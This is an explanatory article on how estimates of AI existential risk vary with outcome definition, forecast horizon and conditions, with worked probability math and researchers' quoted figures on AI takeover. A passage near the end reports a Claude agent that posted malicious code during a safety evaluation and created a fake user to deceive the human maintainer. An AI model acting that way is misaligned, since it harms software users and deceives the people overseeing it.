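# How estimates of AI doom depend on the forecast horizon

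## What a dated estimate of doom says

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term seems to have first appeared in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the web forum LessWrong, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Most P(doom) estimates in circulation don't specify a time period. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, specified one on September 8, 2026, when he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's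 extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that within days, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange such estimates.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% within ten years averages about 1% a year, but his estimate for the next year alone would presumably be lower. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he rates the risk from existing models as low and worries about future systems that could improve themselves and escape human control. On that view, the coming year is safer than the average year of the decade.

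Hubinger would have to give at least a 10% chance of doom over the next century, because the century includes the next decade. How much higher he would go depends on what he expects after 2036. Two people who agree completely about the next ten years could still give very different estimates for the century. Somebody who thinks humanity will be safe once it survives the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might say 12%. Somebody who expects every later decade to be as dangerous as this one would say about 65%, because a 90% chance of surviving each decade gives about a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9 to the tenth power).

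### Which outcome

Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others also include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Most published estimates concern one of four outcomes.

The strictest definition of doom is human extinction, which is the one Hubinger uses. Surveys often ask instead about a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity (some 800 million people) within five years. The survivors might rebuild, so this need not be an existential catastrophe. Takeover, or permanent disempowerment, means that AI systems hold power over the future and people cannot take it back, whether or not anybody dies. The broadest definition is a future much worse than it could have been. A comment on the essay *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom).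 One pictures machines stripping humans for their atoms. The other pictures a slow disempowerment in which no one dies and everyone may even live very well, but humanity misses out on almost all the value the future might have held.

This choice changes the estimate a lot, even for a single forecaster. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, published his probabilities in April 2023, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out. He gave 22% to an AI takeover. He also gave 20% to more than half of humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years.

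The 20% splits into 11 points for deaths in a takeover and 9 points for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% includes the 22 points for takeover and the same 9 points, leaving 15 for other ways of ruining the future. A reporter could therefore have accurately given Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, while a newspaper headline a few days later gave 50%.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, thinks this ambiguity is bad enough that people who worry about AI should drop the term. A reader's comment below the essay gives an example. Alice says 90% because she thinks people will very probably lose control of the world but survive. Bob expects the same future, but he doesn't count losing control as doom, so he says 5%. Alice then wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. Neither of them realizes that they agree about the future and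 differ only in what they mean by "doom".

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. It also counts as mass death, the loss of more than 10% of humanity, if it happens fast enough to meet the five-year condition. So for any given period, a consistent forecaster's estimate for extinction can't be higher than their estimate for either of those outcomes. Mass death and takeover have no such ordering, since each can happen without the other.

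### Which period

The forecast horizon is the period that a probability covers. Some horizons end on a set date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is part of the project, spent years studying experts whose predictions were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, though Harford notes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. A horizon with a fixed end date gets shorter as time passes, so "by 2030" covers a few years when read in late 2026 but almost no time when read in December 2029.

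Hubinger's "next decade" is a rolling horizon, a period of set length that starts on the day of the forecast. His forecast runs to September 2036. If he posts the same sentence in 2030, it will be a new forecast that runs to 2040. Someone can say "10% within the next decade" every year for thirty years without contradiction.

Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI is built, so their calendar dates aren't yet known. They would end in 2040 if that AI arrives in 2030, but in 2055 if it arrives in 2045. In the second case, an extinction in 2054 could count toward Christiano's 20% but would come too late for any forecast about 2050. When a reader asked whether the ten-year limit also applied to a line in his list about takeovers "further down the line", Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, but that he hadn't drawn the distinction and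 his views weren't precise enough to do so.

Many of the famous estimates have no stated period. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Readers have to guess the period, and they guess differently. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, takes people to mean that humans will go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years", because with no time limit the probability is one, since the universe itself will end. But according to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future.

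That is less silly than Marcus's remark might suggest, because he is talking about the certainty of extinction from any cause. The chance that AI is the cause can level off well below one, even over unlimited time, because something else may wipe out humanity first, or people may get through the dangerous period and stay safe afterwards.

### With and without an "if"

Two of the readings of p(doom) that King lists give the chance that we die within a set period, 5–10 years in one and 80–200 years in the other. Two others assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in one case and superintelligence in the other, and give the chance that we die shortly afterward. Estimates that assume something else is true are conditional. An unconditional estimate has to allow for the possibility that the assumption is false.

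Christiano made a conditional claim of this kind in September 2026. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he wrote, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.) The claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence and alignment hasn't improved enough by then. A person could accept this and still have a low p(doom) for 2040, because they think superintelligence is far off or that the alignment work will get done. In an invented example, a person puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50%, the chance of doom by 2040 given AGI by then at 40%, and the risk without AGI as negligible. Their unconditional p(doom) for 2040 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so quoting the 40% as their p(doom) would double it.

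An estimate with an event-based horizon assumes that the event happens. Christiano's 20% "within ten years of building powerful AI" doesn't account for how likely anyone is to build it. The figure stays close to 20% if you're sure somebody will, but falls to 10% if you think there's only an even chance of that this century.

Estimates can also depend on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. In 2023 Christiano gave a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent one. With no effort at all, he said about 50%. If the lack of effort went on indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he said maybe 80–90%. He added that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent scenario, which seems right, because it is hard to describe a world where companies and governments do nothing about a danger they can see. Quoting the 80–90% without its condition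 and its unlimited period misrepresents his estimate of the risk.

### A longer period cannot have a lower figure

The only logical constraint on how these figures vary with the horizon is that a longer horizon cannot have a lower cumulative probability, which is the chance that the event happens by the end of the horizon. This holds for estimates of the same event by the same forecaster at the same moment. If AI kills everybody by 2050, it has also killed everybody by 2100, so P(T ≤ 2050) ≤ P(T ≤ 2100), where T is the year of the catastrophe.

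The rule applies even to rough guesses. Someone who guesses 10% for the decade can't consistently guess 5% for the century, because the century includes the decade. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has given an estimate of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

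In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humans are extinct by 2050. The two figures are consistent, but they leave at most about 3 percentage points for extinction after 2050 and doom in which people survive, combined. This is a strong opinion about timing that readers could not have inferred from the 12% alone.

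The rule also helps to separate real disagreements from apparent ones. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, and the death of all humans includes the death of a billion, so anyone who accepts his figure must give more than 10% to AI killing a billion people by 2050. The AI forecasters that Harford describes give less than 5%. Their broader outcome and longer period should make their estimate higher than Hubinger's, so the gap shows that they think the danger is smaller.

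A longer period must have at least as high a chance of doom as a shorter one only if both estimates cover the same event, start from the same date, and come from the same forecaster at the same moment. You can consistently give 25% to disempowerment by 2050 and 10% to extinction by 2100, because those are different events. You can also give 10% for one decade on Monday and 5% for a century on Friday if you changed your mind in between, or if your estimates simply vary. Christiano, for example, might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. And because the start dates differ, the chance of doom between 2050 and 2060 can be lower than the chance between now and 2030.

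### What can fall

People do report falling risk, and sometimes they are right. Three quite different things can go down.

The yearly risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Suppose it is 2% this year, 1% next year and 0.5% the year after. The cumulative probability then goes from 2% to almost 3% and then to about 3.5%. It rises more slowly each year but never falls. A forecaster can therefore believe, without contradiction, that the world is getting safer every year and give a higher figure for 2100 than for 2050.

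The chance of doom by a fixed date can also fall as that date gets closer. Suppose someone says 5% by 2050 today. If everybody is still alive in January 2049, that person will probably give a much lower number, because only two years of risk remain instead of more than twenty. This is consistent with the rule because the two forecasts are made at different times. But an alarming new system in 2045 could instead push the estimate for 2050 above 5%.

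Finally, the figure can fall because the person giving it is inconsistent. Someone asked about 2050 in one conversation and 2100 in another may give a lower figure for 2100, even though nothing happened in between to change their mind. The lower figure then doesn't reflect a lower risk. At least one answer is wrong, and the forecaster has to raise the figure for 2100, lower the one for 2050, or do both.

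## How risk adds up, and how quiet years change it

The risk over several years is one minus the product of the chances of getting through each year. In an invented example, the yearly risk (which statisticians call the hazard rate) is 4% in 2027, 6% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Humanity's chance of getting through 2027 is 0.96. Its chance of getting through both 2027 and 2028 is 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.902, and its chance of getting through all three years is 0.902 × 0.90 = 0.812, so the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2029 is about 19%.

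Write h₁ for the risk in the first year, h₂ for the risk in the second year if the world survived the first, and so on. The cumulative probability after n years is then

P(T ≤ n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

where T is the number of years until the catastrophe.

Adding the three yearly risks would have given 20%, which is slightly too high because it applies the risks of 2028 and 2029 even to worlds that ended in 2027. The error is small when the risks are small, but adding ten years of risk at 10% a year would give 100%, when the correct figure is 65%.

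The order of the years does not affect the total. With 10% in 2027 and 4% in 2029, the total would still be 19%, though people would have less time to do anything about the risk.

A catastrophe can of course happen on any day, so there is also a continuous version. Split a year into n equal parts, each with a risk of h/n. The chance of surviving the year is (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−h) as the parts get shorter. Multiplying the survival chances of successive years adds up their exponents, so for a rate that varies over time

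P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral is the area under a graph of the risk rate from now until year t. An area of 0.1 gives a cumulative probability of 9.5%, 0.69 gives 50%, and 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the area, so a forecaster who draws a sharp spike around 2030 and one who draws a low plateau lasting the whole century will agree about 2100 if their areas are equal.

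### Converting from one period to another

If the yearly risk is constant, the risk over one period determines the risk over any other. A probability *P* over *a* years becomes 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*b*/*a*) over *b* years. Under this assumption, Hubinger's 10% for the decade from September 2026 implies 1.05% a year and 23% by the end of 2050. The same formula gives the figures below.

| Yearly risk | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | 100 years | Time until the odds are even |
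|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% | 69 years |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% | 6.6 years |

Assuming a constant risk makes sense for something like asteroid strikes, because the danger will be much the same next century as it is in this one. It is a poor guess for AI, because the systems, the laws and the people in charge will all change between 2026 and 2036.

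Forecasters' own estimates are often inconsistent with a constant yearly risk. Vitalik Buterin, for example, gives a 9% chance of extinction by 2050 and an overall p(doom) of 12%. If the yearly risk were constant, the 9% would imply about 0.37% a year, and the total would pass 12% around 2060. He must therefore think that the yearly risk drops a lot around the middle of the century, or that most of the risk comes before then.

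Many researchers expect the danger to be concentrated around an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon surpasses every human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives this about a 20% chance before 2029 and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%. Neither view suggests that the risk is the same every year. The constant-risk formula is still a useful baseline, because comparing a forecaster's figures for two horizons with it can show whether they expect the yearly risk to rise or fall. The comparison works only if both figures answer the same question, which they often don't.

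### Christiano's 10% and his coin flip

Paul Christiano gave two such figures within about a week in November 2026. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano found it hard to say what counts as high, but called a takeover in that time "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible.

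The one-year figure comes from *Paul Christiano*, a November 16 podcast (Patel, 2026). Asked for the risk of a takeover, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

A 10% risk over one year and a 50% risk over three years seem to imply that the yearly risk rises steeply. A constant 10% a year gives only 1 − 0.9³ = 27% over three years. For the total to reach 50%, the chance of surviving all three years must be 0.5. The chance of surviving the first year is 0.9, so the chance that those who survive it also survive the next two must be 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556. Their risk over those two years would be 44%. Spread evenly, that is about 25% a year (the square root of 0.556 is 0.745), two and a half times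 the first year's risk.

Christiano never did this sum, and he might well reject it, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The coin flip is his estimate if development goes as fast as possible, while the 10% includes the chance that it won't. In his next sentence to Patel, he said that if developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them down, the risk over the year is "significantly more than a 10% risk". That higher risk is the one to compare with the coin flip, but he didn't say how much higher it is.

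If Christiano meant 15%, the second and third years would need a risk of about 23% each to reach 50%. If he meant 21%, the yearly risk would stay at 21%. He told the Toronto audience that "much of the risk is further out", but a flat 21% a year fits that remark, because it puts about 21 of the 50 percentage points in the first year and 29 in the next two. So the popular pairing of 10% and 50% is not good evidence that he expects the yearly risk to rise.

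Another option is to keep the 10% and look for a three-year figure that also allows for a slowdown, but he gave none. He hopes governments will sharply slow AI development and so bring the real risk below 50%, but says it would remain "exceptionally high" even then. A three-year figure that allows for this must be at least his 10% for one year, and is presumably below 50%. That range includes the 27% implied by a constant yearly risk, but it also includes 40%.

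News reports have blurred these conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), the three-year figure applies if AI labs "fail to take proactive steps". That is a different condition, because a lab could take proactive steps, such as testing its models carefully, locking down its secrets and hiring hundreds of safety researchers, and still develop AI as fast as it can. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is closer to what Wells heard, with a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can".

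The 10% is also less precise than headlines made it seem, since "more like 10% than 1%" could include 6%. Starting from 6% would raise the risk needed in each later year only from 25% to 27%.

### Setting 2023 beside 2026

Christiano's 2023 estimates started from the day somebody builds powerful AI, but his 2026 estimates start from November 2026, whether or not anybody builds it. Because the starting points differ, it would be wrong to say that his p(doom) went from 22% to 50% in three and a half years.

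Christiano's 2023 estimate of 22% for an AI takeover covers the same outcome as his 2026 estimate. In Toronto he defined a takeover as AI systems that pursue their own goals and "call the shots", so that anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits the 22% into 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems go on to build. In 2023 he also gave a 20% chance of mass death. In 2026 he thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in or soon after a takeover, but he didn't give a number.

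The 22% assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, whereas the coin flip assumes a race, so the two aren't directly comparable. A closer match for the coin flip is the 50% that Christiano gave in 2023 for a takeover by human-built AI with no effort to avoid one. Even this comparison is loose, because companies in a race may still put real work into safety. But racing is a milder assumption than making no effort, and three years from a fixed day is a tighter limit than ten years from whenever powerful AI arrives. If his views hadn't changed, the 2026 figure should therefore have been lower than the 2023 one. It was about the same, so he has probably become more worried about what happens in a race, and not just about how soon powerful AI will come. A firmer conclusion isn't possible, because he himself credited his numbers with only half a significant figure.

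On the other hand, someone who kept his 2023 view of the danger and only expected superintelligence sooner could end up close to his 2026 figure of 10% for the next year. He told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. A third of the old 22% is about 7%, which is closer to 10% than to 1%. The match is rough, since a takeover would have to follow superintelligence within the same year and development might slow.

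### When something else comes first

Something other than AI could end civilization first, and then AI no longer could. Because of these competing risks, the total risk isn't simply the sum of the probabilities for each cause.

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe this century if nothing else causes one first, and nuclear war or a pandemic has a 20% chance of causing one if AI doesn't. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chance of at least one is 44%. Adding the two probabilities gives 50%, which is 6 points too high because it double-counts the cases in which both would have happened.

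AI's share of the 44% depends on timing. If the rates are constant, each cause's chance of coming first is proportional to its rate. The rates per century are −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for AI and −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for the rest, so AI comes first in 0.357 / 0.580 = 62% of the catastrophes. That gives a 27% chance that AI causes the first catastrophe and a 17% chance that something else does. These add up to 44% because only one cause can come first.

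Over one century, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is 30% if no other catastrophe can happen first and 27% if one can. This small difference grows with time. Over ten centuries at the same rates, the probabilities are 97% and 61%, and the second never exceeds 62%, no matter how long the period. Christiano's 80–90% for an indefinite lack of effort is an estimate of the first kind, because he assumed that nothing else went wrong.

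Real dangers aren't independent either. A war over chip factories might delay powerful AI by a decade, and a race to build powerful AI might start that war. Removing one danger would then change the size of the other, by an amount no formula can give.

Adding the probabilities of two outcomes also double-counts any overlap when both come from a single cause. Christiano's estimates of 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death both include an 11% chance that the two happen together, so the chance of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%.

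In the Toronto lectures, Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Wells put the article under the line "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because with competing risks the most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. If somebody has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% of cancer and 20% of heart disease, AI is the most likely cause, but they will probably die of something else.

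### What a quiet year does to an estimate

Call a year quiet if the catastrophe doesn't happen in it. When a quiet year ends, the forecaster discards the worlds in which the catastrophe came that year and shares out the probability among those that remain. If F(t) is the cumulative probability up to year t, the chance of a catastrophe in the next s years is

P(T ≤ t + s | T > t) = (F(t + s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

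For Christiano's two headline figures, this is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 44%. Someone who took both figures at face value would put the chance of a takeover by November 2029 at 50% today and would lower it to 44% after a quiet year, even though they expect the two remaining years to be much more dangerous than the one that has passed.

If the yearly risk is known to be 1% and never changes, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 is 21% at the start of 2027, 13% at the start of 2037 and 4% at the start of 2047. The chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years is 9.6% on all three dates.

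A forecaster who keeps the same probability for a fixed date as that date approaches is raising their estimate of the yearly risk without noticing. Someone who gives 21% by 2050 in 2027, and still gives 21% in 2037, has raised the average yearly risk from about 1% to about 1.8%. There may be good reasons for the increase, but it is a new opinion.

### Why the expected change is zero

Every quiet year lowers the estimate for 2050, but forecasters don't lower it in advance, because a quiet year isn't guaranteed. With a yearly risk of 1%, the estimate for 2050 is 21.4% at the start of 2027. There is a 99% chance that the year is quiet and the estimate falls to 20.6%, and a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens and the probability rises to 100%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.99 × 20.6% + 0.01 × 100% = 21.4%, the same as the starting estimate.

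Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the general rule its name in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that might turn up,

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H after seeing E. The left side is today's estimate, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. The two are always equal, so a likely small change in one direction has to balance an unlikely large change in the other.

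Yudkowsky takes his example of people breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers treated a woman's fear as a sign of guilt, but they also treated a lack of fear as a sign of guilt, because witches were said to put on a bold front. If both observations count toward guilt, neither can be evidence of it. Someone makes the same mistake if they take every AI accident as proof of danger and every year without one as proof that AI systems are waiting for a better time to act.

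In 2018, a person worried about AI told the philosopher Carlsmith that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith treats the remark as offhand but points out that if a frightening result from an experiment would raise your estimate of the risk, a reassuring result from the same experiment has to lower it.

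The rule also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Suppose you now put AI doom at 1%, and think there is a 30% chance that you will one day put it at 10% or more. Those future estimates alone add at least 0.3 × 10% = 3% to the average, which is more than your present 1%. Either your present estimate is too low or your 30% is too high. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million (and later thought even that too high). A person with that estimate should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

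Carlsmith's earlier estimates had failed a similar test. In a previous report, he had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and of sufficiently advanced AI arriving by then at 65%. If nearly all the danger comes from such AI, the risk once it exists is 5 / 65, or about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would warrant when facing machines that surpass people at science and strategy, so he concluded that the 5% was too low. He says that trusting his future reaction was a judgment call. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, knows that a crash will feel much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

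### When nobody knows the yearly risk

It is unrealistic to assume that the yearly risk is known to be 1%. People disagree about it by factors of a hundred, and a sensible forecaster will be unsure who is right. Quiet years then both shorten the time left in the forecast and provide evidence about how dangerous the world is.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe is 65.1% at the higher rate and 1.0% at the lower one, so the forecaster's estimate is the average, 33%.

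Now suppose ten years pass quietly. A dangerous world gets through them with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and a safe one with probability 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990. The chance of living in the dangerous world has dropped from 50% to 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.990) = 26%. The risk over the next ten years is 0.26 × 65.1% + 0.74 × 1.0%, or about 18%.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the world is the dangerous one | Risk over the next ten years |
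|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 11% | 8% |
| 30 | 4% | 4% |

The estimate falls even though this is a rolling horizon. Each year of survival makes the dangerous world less likely, which lowers the forecaster's average yearly risk across the two worlds, although the risk doesn't fall within either one.

The mix is another reason to distrust the conversion formula. If 33% per decade came from a constant yearly risk, the risk over a century would be 98%. For this forecaster it is 55%, which combines near certainty in the dangerous world with about 10% in the safe one. A person who suspects they may be wrong about the danger can give a high figure for the coming decade and a figure well below certainty for the century, even if they don't expect safety to improve.

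However, a quiet year can still be frightening, as 2026 was for many researchers. Constantin reports that Christiano, explaining why he had become more worried, pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In Toronto, he described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent then created a fake user to help convince the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. Christiano said the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". The mathematician Olle Häggström was also growing more worried. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) argues that recent events point to huge changes "within months rather than years".

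An example with invented numbers shows how such a warning can outweigh a quiet year. It again starts from even odds between a dangerous world, with a risk of 10% a year, and a safe one, with 0.1%. One quiet year lowers the chance of the dangerous world only to 0.900 / (0.900 + 0.999) = 47%. If the same year brings an incident that was 80% likely in the dangerous world and 40% likely in the safe one, that chance rises to 64%. If the incident was equally likely in both worlds, the chance should stay at 47%, however alarming the incident was. Much of the argument over AI incidents is about how much more likely they are in a dangerous world than in a safe one, but people seldom state that ratio.

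### Do quiet years before powerful AI count?

If only AI far more capable than today's could take over the world, then the years before such AI exists would pass without a takeover, however dangerous it later proved to be. In that case, having survived those years is no reason to think that later ones will be safer.

In the two-worlds example, suppose powerful AI arrives after ten years. Until then the yearly risk is 0.1% in both worlds, and afterwards it rises to 10% in the dangerous one. Both worlds are equally likely to survive the first ten years, so the odds between them are still even when powerful AI arrives. The risk over the following ten years is then 33% rather than 18%. The objection is correct under these assumptions, because quiet years are evidence of safety only to the extent that they were less likely in the dangerous world.

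Quiet years can still be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who was confident in 2023 that it would arrive by 2025 has learned something from its absence. If they just keep pushing back the date, they are ignoring a failed prediction. Later arrival also leaves less time for a catastrophe before any fixed date, so their estimate of the risk by 2050 should fall, even if they think powerful AI is no less dangerous than before.

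When powerful AI seems to be coming on schedule, the estimate should rise. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. A tenth of such waterfalls are big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If you pass the mile without seeing a sign, that chance rises to 10%. You were 80% sure it would rise, which is consistent with conservation of expected evidence because the other 20% of the time the sign appears and your risk drops to zero.

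So a person who has always thought that powerful AI is likely but not certain, and that the danger from it is modest, can expect to become more worried as it gets closer, but not very much more. In the boat example, the missing sign justifies going from 8% to 10%. Someone who goes from 8% to 50% must have either learned something else, perhaps that the water sounds louder than it should, or made a careless first estimate.

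The objection is strongest if a severe danger looks the same as a mild one until it is almost too late to avoid. Carlsmith thinks some dangers from AI could be like this, with things looking fairly fine until they aren't, but he expects people to get clues about many of the others. Researchers can already test whether current models deceive their overseers, whether training removes the deception, and whether the problem gets better or worse as models become more capable. A decade of good results on such tests would be some evidence that the risk is lower, but a decade in which nobody ran them would provide almost none. The objection applies to treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence, and much less to everything else people learn in the meantime.

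It also loses force as the predicted danger gets close. An observer in November 2026 might give even odds to Christiano's coin flip and to a skeptic who puts the yearly risk at 0.1%. If developers race at full speed for three years and no takeover happens, the observer should cut the chance that Christiano was right from 50% to 33% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.997)). If governments slow development instead, the lack of a takeover is no evidence against Christiano's estimate, which assumed a race.

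What the observer would have learned from the three years also depends on whether superintelligence had arrived by then. If it hadn't, the observer would mainly have learned that Christiano's dates were too early, and could still think him right about the danger. If it had, and people were still in charge, the danger would look smaller. Another of Grace's examples in Carlsmith's essay is similar. The chance of a car accident today rises as departure approaches and the trip hasn't been canceled, and starts to fall only once the car is on the road.

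## Building an estimate from the date powerful AI arrives

If the serious danger begins only once powerful AI exists, a forecaster can split one hard question into three. They estimate when powerful AI will arrive, how likely it then is to cause a catastrophe, and how long after its arrival the catastrophe would come. The answers combine into a probability for any horizon:

P(doom by T) = Σ P(arrival in year a) × P(doom | arrival in a) × P(lag ≤ T − a)

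The symbol Σ means that the forecaster calculates the product for every possible arrival year a up to T and adds the results. P(doom | arrival in a) is the chance that AI arriving in year a ever causes a catastrophe. The lag is the time from arrival to catastrophe, so the last factor excludes catastrophes after T.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2040 and 2060, and a 25% chance of not arriving this century. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, 12% and 8% for the three dates, because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. If a catastrophe happens, they think it is equally likely to come five or fifteen years after arrival.

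For doom by 2045, arrival in 2030 contributes 0.25 × 0.20 × 1 = 5 percentage points, because both possible lags end by then. Arrival in 2040 contributes 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 1.5 points, because only the shorter lag ends by 2045. Arrival in 2060 contributes nothing, so the total is 6.5%. By 2100 every lag has ended, so the total is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10%.

The formula leaves out harm from AI too weak to count as powerful, such as an attack by a terrorist group that used a chatbot to design a pathogen. A forecaster who worries about this risk has to add it separately. The formula also treats arrival as happening in a single year, though AI may become powerful gradually, and at some tasks long before others.

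### Arrival dates from an expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys superforecasters and experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The superforecasters have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

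Those three dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 80% by 2100. On the panel's figures, the chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, compared with 2050 if AGI is assumed to arrive this century.

The table shows the result for three lags if AGI has a 10% chance of causing doom, regardless of when it arrives. The 10% is an illustration, not the panel's forecast. The arrival probability is spread evenly between the panel's dates, starting from the end of 2026.

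| Assumed lag | Doom by 2050 | Doom by 2065 | Doom by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 years | 2.2% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 30 years | 0% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

A ten-year lag nearly halves the figure for 2050, because almost half of the arrivals by 2050 come after 2040. It barely changes the figure for 2100, because the panel expects few arrivals in the 2090s. Forecasters therefore need an opinion about the lag to give a figure for 2050, but can almost ignore it for 2100 unless they think it could last for decades.

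Christiano put almost all of his takeover risk within ten years of powerful AI. Others expect AGI to take a while to change the world. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers how long AGI might take to spread through the economy. It could spread quickly because it could install itself and train a company's staff to use it. Regulation could slow this down, and it accounts for almost all of the chance he gives to a gap of more than ten years, though he notes that even Waymo's driverless cars have had a regulatory delay of only about five years. A slow spread would delay a takeover that depends on AI running factories and power grids more than it would delay one that begins inside an AI company.

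The answers to LEAP's question also depend on its wording. The question is how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

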